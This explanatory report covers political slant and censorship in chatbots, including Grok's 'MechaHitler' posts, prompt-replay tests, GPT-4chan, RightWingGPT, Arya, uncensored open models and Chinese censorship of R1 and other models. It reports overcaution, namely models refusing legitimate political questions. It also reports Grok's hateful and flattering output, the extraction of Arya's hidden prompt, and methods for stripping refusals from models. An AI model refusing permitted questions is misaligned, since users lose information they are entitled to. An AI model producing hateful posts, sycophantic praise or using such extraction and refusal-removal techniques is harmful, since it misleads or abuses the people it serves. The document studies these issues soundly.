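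Several commentators blamed the public lines instead. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* argues that the instructions about biased media and political incorrectness probably led to Grok's posts. They may have contributed but are unlikely to have been enough. xAI restored the line on political incorrectness a week later, and no similar wave of posts followed. Mowshowitz is confident that adding that line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything like this. The journalist Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, also doubts that an edited prompt fully explains what happened.

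On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Users did try to provoke it, and some set traps. Mowshowitz warns that a post can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything Grok was responding to. The Polish replies also fit Musk's explanation, since a chatbot that copies the tone of angry users will insult the politicians they dislike. But Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. Musk's explanation also overlaps with xAI's, because the restored instructions included one to imitate the people Grok was talking to.

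Training is the hardest cause to assess. Mowshowitz thinks that fine-tuning played a large part, because Musk's posts suggested that xAI was retraining Grok at the time, and because a few instructions seem too weak to cause such extreme results. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. An AI researcher who posts under the name roon argued that instructions that contradict the worldview a model learned in training turn it into a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Roon's preferred method would be to train the model on thousands of carefully written examples of how to answer touchy questions.

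Deleting a few lines from the prompt ended the episode, which suggests that new training was not the main cause. The private version did not show the same behaviour, which also points away from training unless that version ran on a different model. But training must have played some part, because Grok had to learn the vocabulary of online antisemitism before any prompt could make it use those terms. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise concludes that Grok's training, instructions and the material it collects probably all contributed.

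The most likely explanation combines these causes. The restored lines instructed Grok to match the posts around it, and some of those posts were extremist. Once a thread contained one hateful reply, the model was more likely to add another. But Mowshowitz describes an earlier exchange in which Grok claimed that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and suggested that they used films to spread progressive ideas. If that exchange took place before the night of 7 July, the restored lines cannot have caused it, and Grok was already moving toward hateful replies.

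### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon found that, when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's. Willison tested this by asking which side Grok supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and requesting one word. As *Ars Technica* recounts in *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, the visible reasoning showed Grok searching X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It then answered "Israel".

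In tests by the news agency AFP, published by SpaceDaily, Grok consulted Musk's posts for some questions but not for most. When AFP asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts, found nothing there about the election, and noted that one candidate's proposals might conflict with "Elon's vision". The Decoder reported that changing "Who do you support?" to "Who should one support?" produced a longer answer with a range of sources and arguments on each side.

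Willison thought that nobody had intended this, and xAI agreed a few days later. The company wrote that Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinions of its own as an AI, knew that xAI had built it, and therefore searched for what xAI or Musk had said. This is plausible, and it would explain why the wording mattered so much, since only a question about Grok's own view would trigger that reasoning. It doesn't explain why the model treated the company owner's opinions as its own. That tendency probably came from training, since it wasn't in any published instructions.

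Grok 4 had also begun to give its surname as "MechaHitler". It had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found jokes about its own posts from the previous week. A chatbot that can search the web may find and repeat its own worst output, even after the developer has corrected the original fault.

xAI dealt with both problems by adding instructions. As Willison (2025) records, one told Grok to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI also promised a fix to the model itself, presumably because the instructions only covered up the problem.

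Although Grok's prompts were on GitHub, observers disagreed about what xAI had changed. BusinessGhana reported that the company seemed to have removed the permission to be politically incorrect, while MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that line in the new text. Both may be right, because xAI keeps separate prompt files for different versions of Grok. To work out which instructions shaped a particular answer, a reader has to know which file applied, when the answer appeared, and whether the file was complete.

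### How far did the prompts move Grok's answers?

The New York Times published the most systematic analysis of how xAI's adjustments changed Grok's answers in September 2025. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by reapplying the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The analysis covered thousands of answers, according to the radio station WBUR (2025).

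By 11 July, the updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had shifted to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes the same split.

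Individual answers changed a great deal within days:

| Subject | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 | Could not answer without neutral statistics (May) | The left, judging by the number of incidents (6 July) |
| The number of genders | "potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two; the earlier idea was "subjective fluff" (11 July) |
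| The greatest threat to Western civilisation | "misinformation and disinformation" | "low fertility rates" |

The last of these changed after Musk saw the first answer and promised to "fix that by morning". He has long been concerned about low birth rates. That change concerns values, because no fact-check could settle which threat is greatest. The answer on violence, by contrast, makes a claim about evidence. It counts incidents, while the June answer that had annoyed Musk was about deaths, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion without making either figure false.

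The experiment is stronger evidence than any collection of screenshots because the reporters asked fixed questions and varied only the instructions. They could therefore attribute the changes in Grok's answers largely to the prompts, provided that the underlying model stayed the same. They also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder fairly concludes from this evidence that the slant of the public version was an editorial choice by xAI. However, "neutral" is relative here, because Westwood and colleagues found that Americans of both parties saw a left slant in most companies' models. Without its instructions, Grok may simply have returned to its competitors' usual lean.

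The leftward movement is harder to explain, because nobody at xAI seems to have wanted it. An instruction to distrust the media and think independently may make a model rely more on its training data, which may lean further left on social issues than on economic ones. The answer about genders was an exception even to this pattern. Evidently, a developer can shift many answers quickly by editing a prompt, but can't choose the direction of each one.

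The Times measured how Grok's answers shifted, and an answer can move right and still be left of centre. Its method also left out much of the context Grok has on X, such as the thread a user is replying to. The antisemitic posts depended heavily on those threads, so survey questions might have missed the problem.

Other outsiders could run similar checks more often. Chatbots give varying answers to the same question, which makes it hard to tell a real change from chance. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which mentions Grok as an example, proposes comparing two sets of answers with a statistical test. The user of the test decides how strong the evidence must be to count as a shift. The method could detect an unannounced change across many subjects, but it could not show whether the developer had altered the prompt, the sources or the model.

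### From November 2025 to Grok 4.7

In November 2025, four months after the July prompts, some conservatives were still complaining that Grok leaned left. PJ Media (2025), a conservative site, reported that Grok had recommended voting for every Democrat on a sample Virginia ballot and for the Democratic governor's redistricting measure in California. These few examples came from people who were unhappy with the result, and they don't establish how Grok usually answered, but several users reported similar recommendations.

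Later that month, around the release of Grok 4.1, the chatbot began praising Musk to an absurd degree. It said he was fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and would probably beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Users then competed to get the silliest praise out of it, and in one reply it claimed that Musk would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the chatbot, and many of the replies disappeared from X.

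Manipulation by users better explains the resurrection claim than the plain comparisons with athletes, since asking which of two men is fitter is not manipulation. In July, xAI had instructed Grok not to adopt Musk's opinions, but that instruction did not cover opinions about Musk. The praise could have come from an instruction, flattering posts on X or something in the new model's training, and xAI has not published enough to show which.

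The next version that Musk promoted for its politics was Grok 4.20, which entered public testing in February 2026. He called it "BASED" and said it was the only AI that did not equivocate when asked whether America stood on stolen land. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes screenshots that Musk and others shared. Grok answered "No" to that question, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the matter complex. Grok also answered "No" when asked whether Donald Trump was racist, and "yes" when asked whether Trump had been right to attack Iran. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that other major models had been "lobotomized by the woke mind virus".

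In these examples, Grok was more willing to give a one-word answer, and its answers favoured the American right. Only the first difference is a matter of having fewer restrictions. ChatGPT also gave a one-word verdict on Iran, though its answer was "no". A firm yes or no doesn't show that a chatbot has considered the evidence more carefully than one that declines to choose.

Broader tests found less striking results for later models. In the Washington Post's experiment of June 2026, Grok 4.3 still gave only left-leaning arguments more often than it gave only right-leaning ones. By October, Grok 4.7 was mostly choosing Republicans in Convovo's election test, but it had web search on and was required to pick a candidate. Because the tests used different versions and methods, their results can't establish that Grok moved steadily to the right.

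In 2023 Musk blamed the internet for chatbots' politics, but in August 2026 he attributed AI bias to the political views of the San Francisco Bay Area and described Grok as "California plus Texas, so more centered". Basenor's *What Shapes Grok's Political Alignment?* (2026) takes this to mean that both the training data and the culture of xAI's staff matter. Both of Musk's explanations could be true, since people choose the text a model learns from and then judge its answers, but neither remark identifies a document, a rating rule or a training run that anyone could examine.

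xAI has become more open in some respects. It had published no technical description of Grok when Grok 4 appeared, and it now issues model cards. These still reveal very little about the training data. Musk also acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's GPT models. If those outputs included political answers, Grok may have learned some of ChatGPT's lean directly, and xAI's prompts would then have been working against material that the company had chosen to include. Even the prompts may not be fully visible. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) draws attention to the hidden text in Convovo's requests to Grok.

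## What do other politically adjusted or unrestricted models show?

xAI changed Grok's training, instructions and sources at different times, often without announcing it, so it is hard to tell what each change did. Several other projects changed fewer things at once. They include two models that individual researchers built cheaply, two chatbots for American conservatives, and an image generator that Google adjusted to show a wider range of people.

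### GPT-4chan and the truthfulness test

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. According to The Next Web, Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a small open model, on more than 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories fill much of that board, and the model learned to write the same way. Kilcher then had ten bots post on /pol/, where they wrote more than a tenth of one day's posts. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, soon blocked downloads.

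Kilcher also ran GPT-4chan through a set of standard tests. It scored higher than GPT-J and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Fortune (2022) quotes Kilcher's conclusion that "fine-tuning on 4chan officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

The figures don't support this. In the multiple-choice version of the test, GPT-4chan picked the true answer 22.5 per cent of the time, while random guessing would score 22.6 per cent. The Gradient (2022) pointed out that GPT-J and GPT-3 had done even worse than guessing. That is possible because many of the wrong options are myths common on the web, so a model trained on a lot of web text tends to pick them. Larger versions of GPT-3 scored lower than smaller ones, apparently for the same reason. If a model loses some of what it learned from that text,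 its score will rise towards that of random guessing. The Gradient argues that training GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised its score even more. Nobody seems to have tried this, but the reasoning is sound. By comparison, a model that Anthropic tested at about that time scored 31 per cent, which does require some ability to tell the true answer from the myth.

GPT-4chan also scored higher than GPT-J when the models wrote their own answers. This version of the test counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false statement, so refusals, expressions of doubt and true but irrelevant remarks all pass. A model trained on forum posts may often have given answers unrelated to the question. Another language model marked the answers, and its training included few written like 4chan posts.

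TruthfulQA is good at identifying models that repeat popular errors, but near the bottom of its scale it can't distinguish more knowledgeable models from less knowledgeable ones. Fortune reported that Kilcher admitted the benchmark might be at fault. His model card, *GPT-4chan*, warns users not to treat the model's output as correct or truthful, but also repeats that the model significantly outperforms GPT-J on truthfulness. The scores are too close to chance to show whether training on 4chan posts made GPT-J more or less truthful.

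### RightWingGPT

David Rozado wanted to see how hard it would be to reverse a chatbot's political lean. For *Danger in the Machine* (2023), he first gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes, and 14 of them placed it on the left. He then fine-tuned a closely related OpenAI model on 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers on political subjects. The answers drew partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Another OpenAI model reworded the examples to produce several thousand more. The computing cost was less than $300.

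Rozado named the model RightWingGPT and trained it to favour low taxes, free markets, traditional family values, a larger defence budget, and accepting some loss of civil liberties in exchange for protection from crime and terrorism. It scored right of centre on quizzes that Rozado had kept out of the training. A few people who tried it in a private demonstration agreed that it leaned right.

Political quizzes cover much the same issues, so a new quiz mostly tested whether the model could recognise familiar questions in different words. The low price covered only the adjustment, not OpenAI's original training of the model. Rozado measured the model's politics but not its accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether RightWingGPT got more facts wrong than the model it came from.

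Later experiments moved models left and right by training them on ordinary partisan writing instead of quiz answers. *How Chatbots became Political* describes a second pair of Rozado's models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, which were trained on magazines such as *The New Yorker* and *National Review* and cost about $2,000 together. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes a team that used political discussions on Reddit to move a model left and Truth Social posts to move it right.

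Rozado intended RightWingGPT as a warning that anyone could now build a chatbot for people who want to hear their own views. The paper recommends that chatbots state well-established facts, for example that vaccines do not cause autism, and take no side on questions that evidence can't settle, such as abortion.

### How far right are Arya and Truth Search?

By 2025, conservative companies were offering such chatbots to the public. Brookings tested two of them, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, along with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. It used the Political Compass and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, which sorts people into groups between "progressive left" and "faith and flag conservative". The researchers put each question to each chatbot three times, in a new chat, and asked it to choose one of the quiz's answers. If a chatbot refused, they asked again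 up to five times. They then entered the chatbot's most common answer to each question into the quiz.

Most of the mainstream chatbots answered after one or two reminders and scored left of centre, much as they had in Rozado's tests a year earlier. Brookings found no sign that their makers had moved them right to please the Trump administration. Gemini refused to answer throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. The same chatbot could land on different sides of the centre depending on the quiz. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

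Arya's results were more consistent across the two quizzes. It was the most conservative of the seven on both the economic and social scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz placed it in the "faith and flag" group, the furthest right on its scale. When rating the parties out of 100 for Pew's quiz, Arya gave the Republicans 70 and the Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined to answer.

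Arya was less consistent from one attempt to the next. On 42.5 per cent of the 80 questions, its three answers were not all the same, and sometimes all three differed. It also garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong". Even modest variation can produce a figure this high. If a chatbot gives its usual answer five times out of six, it will give that answer on all three attempts about 58 per cent of the time, or (5/6)³, so its answers will vary on about 42 per cent of questions. A change from "agree" to "strongly agree" also counts as a difference.

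Even so, a chatbot that can't reliably copy two words has something wrong with it. Clumsy fine-tuning may be the cause, because training on a narrow set of examples can damage other skills. A weak underlying model or a setting that makes word choice more random could also be the cause. To find out, Brookings would have had to test Arya's underlying model without Gab's changes, which it did not do.

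It isn't certain that fine-tuning produced Arya's politics. Brookings assumes it did, but Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, notes that Gab has published nothing about how it trained the model. Gab also seems to have used instructions. Soon after the company launched its chatbots, a reporter used prompts designed to expose Arya's instructions. The resulting article, reproduced on downes.ca, lists instructions to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and that climate change is a scam, and to oppose vaccines. Chatbots sometimes invent such lists, but if this one was genuine, Gab told Arya to accept falsehoods about history and science as well as giving it conservative values.

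Andrew Torba, Gab's chief executive, said in 2025 that Arya was the only model that consistently tested in the right-wing quadrant of the Political Compass. The Brookings results are consistent with this, but The Decoder reported that Arya's open answers leaned left more often than right in the Washington Post's June 2026 test. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. The tests also differed, since Brookings asked for Arya's own preferences and made it choose from a list, while the Post let it write short answers about the issues. Grok 4's answers had likewise depended on whether users asked for its own view. Arya may have learned to describe itself as conservative more thoroughly than it learned to argue for conservative positions.

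Truth Search showed almost the reverse pattern to Arya. It cited only conservative outlets, yet it scored left of centre on both scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classed it as "outsider left".

### Why did the sources make so little difference?

Brookings found little sign that anyone had fine-tuned Perplexity's system for Truth Social. The company appears to have changed only the list of outlets that Truth Search could cite.

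Fine-tuning can affect any answer, while a list of sources matters only if the search finds something relevant and the model uses it, which a link below the answer doesn't prove. The quiz questions were a poor match for the sources. When asked whether the government should fund public broadcasting, Truth Search cited an article on that subject, but also others about Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. Those other articles are irrelevant to the question, so the answer probably came from the model's training.

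Even relevant articles might not have moved the score much. A conservative outlet's report on a budget vote consists largely of facts any newspaper would print, and the model can summarise those facts without adopting the outlet's opinion.

Choosing a chatbot's sources can still be an effective way to shift its answers. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, one-sided documents shifted the answers of all four models, but those documents argued about the question the user had asked. Convovo's election test also suggests that Grok's searches influenced its choice of candidates. Truth Search would probably lean further right on a subject that its outlets cover every day, such as a current dispute between Trump and Congress. Political quizzes are likely to miss this effect because they mostly consist of broad statements of principle.

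The quizzes also can't show whether Truth Search's narrow list of permitted outlets makes its answers less accurate. If none of those outlets has covered a scandal, a user who asks about it may get an answer that leaves out important information, and the quiz score would not change.

### Google's image generator

Gab, Truth Social and xAI all wanted an alternative to chatbots they considered too liberal. Google had adjusted its Gemini chatbot in the other direction, and in February 2024 users who asked it for pictures of American founding fathers, senators from the 1800s and Nazi-era German soldiers got a plainly wrong mixture of races and sexes. Brookings calls this the first case to draw wide public attention to political bias in generative AI. Conservatives took it as proof that large technology companies were building "woke" products.

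Image generators trained on pictures from the web tend to draw nearly every doctor as a white man. Google tried to solve this problem by tuning Gemini to show a range of people. It suspended Gemini's drawing of people within days, explaining that it had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

A preference that is harmless in one request can produce a falsehood in another. No fact determines what a doctor in a generated picture should look like, so the developer has to choose some default. But historians know who sat in the United States Senate in 1850, so a picture of it can be wrong. Google's rule made no exception for requests of the second kind. xAI's instructions about South Africa failed in a similar way in 2025, when they affected conversations on unrelated subjects.

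The episode is good evidence that an adjustment with progressive aims can also make a product less accurate. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because users shared the most absurd pictures and there is no published count of how many historical requests went wrong.

Rozado found a milder example in the filter that OpenAI used to detect hateful text in January 2023. Rozado put negative adjectives into otherwise identical sentences about different groups, 6,764 for each group. The filter was more likely to flag a sentence as hateful if it was about women rather than men, or liberals rather than conservatives. An attempt to protect groups that often face abuse might explain the gap between women and men, but not the gap between liberals and conservatives, which Rozado singles out as an exception to the general pattern. A filter like this can make a chatbot's restrictions stricter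 for one side than for the other, though it doesn't make the chatbot state anything false.

### Openly released "uncensored" models

People can remove refusals from openly released models by fine-tuning them on examples in which the model never declines, or by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppressing it. They can also blend an altered model with others to recover skills such as reasoning.

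10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face by at least 1,055 accounts between January 2024 and March 2026. Others republished these models in compressed form 8,164 times, often small enough for a home computer, so a model usually remains available even if its maker deletes it. Output rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338 after a tool released in late 2025 made it possible to uncensor a model with a single command. An AI classifier sorted the models, and the figures count web pages rather than distinct models, so they are better evidence of rapid growth than of exact numbers.

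10a Labs also found 1,643 programs that use or recommend such models. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and many of the rest were for security testing, processing documents or adult fiction. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the programs as openly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or for writing harmful software. The other three quarters could have legitimate or harmful uses. There is also a commercial market for uncensored models, and Venice.ai commissioned one that reportedly refuses only 2.2 per cent of requests.

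Most of this has little to do with party politics, and a model that no longer refuses requests may keep any political lean it already had. That could matter for the 38 per cent of uncensored models that are based on Chinese ones. For instance, a method that targets refusals might leave DeepSeek-V3's stock praise of China in place.

There is much less evidence on these models' accuracy than on their numbers, and direct tests of the released models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The nearest recent result comes from a study of how to stop models from refusing harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added, removed or rearranged the parts of a refusal in the training examples, then tested the models on general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. The scores barely changed. This suggests that a developer can alter how a model refuses without damaging what it knows, but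 these models still had carefully prepared safety training, and a hobbyist's release might do worse.

Andy Arditi and colleagues did test the removal of refusals in the 2024 study that described the suppression method. Most of their altered models did about as well as the originals on general tests, but they did worse on TruthfulQA. Some of that test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects on which the original models had learned to be careful. So removing refusals can leave a model's general knowledge almost unchanged and still make it more likely to repeat a myth. GPT-4chan's improvement over GPT-J on the same test doesn't contradict this, because GPT-J scored below chance and had no safety training to lose.

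General tests also miss the risk that people will use these models to write misinformation. An uncensored model will probably write a persuasive article on request claiming that a vaccine causes infertility, even if it would answer correctly when asked whether the claim is true.

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | What the developer changed | Political or behavioural result | Evidence on accuracy |
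|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Fine-tuning on 134.5 million forum posts | Wrote like an extremist forum | TruthfulQA score no better than guessing |
| RightWingGPT | Fine-tuning on 578 chosen answers and reworded copies | Right of centre on new quizzes | None |
| Arya | Probably fine-tuning and instructions | Far right on two quizzes, but often left-leaning in open answers | No systematic test; reported instructions contained falsehoods |
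| Truth Search | The list of sources | Left of centre on two quizzes | No systematic test; many irrelevant citations |
| Gemini's image generator | Tuning to show a range of people | Showed a range even where history ruled it out | Clearly false pictures, at an unknown rate |
| Uncensored open models | Removal of refusals | Far fewer refusals; no political side added | Little change on general tests, but worse on TruthfulQA in 2024 |

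## What happens when a government sets the political line?

Gab and xAI chose their own political adjustments, but Chinese law requires some. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. According to Pan and Xu's 2026 PNAS Nexus article, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the Measures require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. An accurate account of a violent crackdown could harm the nation's image, so a chatbot can't always both follow the rules and answer fully.

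The rules also require companies to use lawful training data, and to screen and retrain their models to prevent banned content. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The think tank CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

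In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by a Swedish government agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues describe the documents companies submit. These include guidelines for vetting training data, a set of test questions, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model give an incomplete answer. In May 2025, a standards committee under the regulator published 31 criteria for a model's output. Sample test questions, apparently from the same committee, treat online promotion of democracy in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. The regulator reportedly runs its own tests, but its exact criteria are secret, so outsiders have to infer the limits from the models' answers.

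### How do developers comply?

Developers can apply the rules when they choose data, during post-training and in the finished product. The regulator said that during a 2025 enforcement campaign, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved the filters that block politically sensitive text.

The effects of post-training are easiest to see in R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, because anyone can run it without DeepSeek's filters. *R1dacted* selected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused 2.7 per cent of them and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China, so a count of refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. When asked for the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan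 had belonged to China since ancient times.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step for these prompts. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found that smaller models trained on R1's output also skipped the reasoning, without using any phrase of refusal, in more than 44 per cent of their responses to sensitive prompts. This suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 on ready-made replies. The training seems to affect mainly direct questions, because *R1dacted* found no sign of censorship when R1 summarised or translated sensitive articles.

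Filters add further restrictions. In DeepSeek's own app, according to Lin, they can interrupt or overwrite an answer. *R1dacted* reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when run privately, but the same model was much stricter on the company's website. Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes tells users to change the subject and then erases the conversation.

### How do Chinese models compare with others?

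Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events the Chinese government had censored on social media, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. Although the question had no obvious link to politics, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

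The gap in factual errors was smaller. Pan and Xu called a response completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and was arrested. DeepSeek failed about 22 per cent of the time, BaiChuan and ChatGLM about 8 per cent, and the American models between 6 and 10 per cent. BaiChuan's low figure is misleading because it refused most of the questions. Refusals can't have counted as errors, or its error rate would have been at least 60 per cent. If the 8 per cent is a share of all its responses, BaiChuan was completely wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered. The automatic marking agreed with human judges 83 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

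Most of these models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year. The American government tested newer ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The political part of the test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

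The evaluation was part of a policy of competing with China, and the commerce secretary announced it with the words "American AI dominates". Its method therefore deserves close examination, particularly the choice of narratives, but Pan and Xu's independent results point in the same direction. NIST's figures also show that a model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question.

| Model | What the test measured | English | Chinese |
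|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Answers that matched misleading Party talking points | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Average share of Party talking points the model agreed with | 7% | 26% |

The DeepSeek figures come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and the others come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi agreed with very few of the talking points in Spanish and Arabic. The rows are not comparable because NIST added questions between the two evaluations. NIST's next report on a DeepSeek model, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), covered only capability and cost.

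A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to political censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the material, while DeepSeek refused only 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. But the subjects DeepSeek refused included free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

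The difference between countries also depends on the type of request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four Chinese and four American models for help with abuses of power, such as rigging elections, and with non-political harms of similar severity. The gap between the Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests. However, randomly reshuffling the country labels produced a difference at least that large 24 per cent of the time, and the difference vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The national difference was much clearer for Pan and Xu's factual questions, probably because a cautious chatbot from any country has a reason to refuse to rig an election but much less reason to refuse those questions.

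### Deliberate adjustment or slanted source text?

A model can repeat a government's position even if nobody trained it to do so. Decades of censorship have removed most discussion of protests from the Chinese web, while state media have filled it with official accounts. A model that learns from this text will have gaps in its knowledge and may adopt the official wording.

Western models learn from some of the same text. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese media in CulturaX, an open training dataset. According to the article, the effects of China's information controls may extend to American chatbots, but the study found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated those models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested, using an automatic classifier that distinguished sanitised Chinese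 text from other text with 91 per cent accuracy.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the two causes by comparing languages. If slanted text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese and American models behaved much more alike, which makes it unlikely that the Chinese models refused simply because they were less capable.

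The timing of the rules is weaker evidence. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was based on a version released before the Measures took effect. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

Liu and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. One version of a request might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two invented cities. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China, and they treated the foreign and invented places much the same.

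They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research similarly found that censors of Chinese social media cared more about posts that could bring people together than about criticism. Slanted source text doesn't easily explain this, because text full of praise for the government wouldn't obviously lead a model to refuse to help its supporters organise. The models were less selective than the censors' priority would suggest, though, since they also refused some plain criticism. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't identify which stage of development produced the pattern, or prove that regulation caused it.

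The behaviour of individual products is more direct evidence. QwQ's website and its downloadable version use the same model, so training text can't account for the website's extra strictness. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found that R1's written reasoning often contained sensitive terms that its answers left out, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the omissions. Most refusals and stock replies are probably deliberate. Training text better explains subtler slant, such as the official phrasing that also appears in Western models. Either cause could explain Kimi's much higher score in Chinese, because a developer has the strongest reason to control answers in the language used by the public in the regulator's country.

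### Can anyone undo it?

In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions. The company said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", eWeek reported. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages and trained R1 on reasoned answers to them, according to the *R1 1776* entry in There's AI For That, a directory of AI tools.

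Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, in which both people and language models checked the answers for evasion. It also reports that R1 1776 did as well as the original model in mathematics and reasoning. An outside study, *R1dacted*, confirmed that the refusals were gone. R1 1776 censored none of the study's 10,030 prompts.

R1 1776 may have become less accurate on the subjects it had learned to discuss. The same researchers compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by getting around its censorship. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58 per cent of cases and o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a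 co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto he had only signed.

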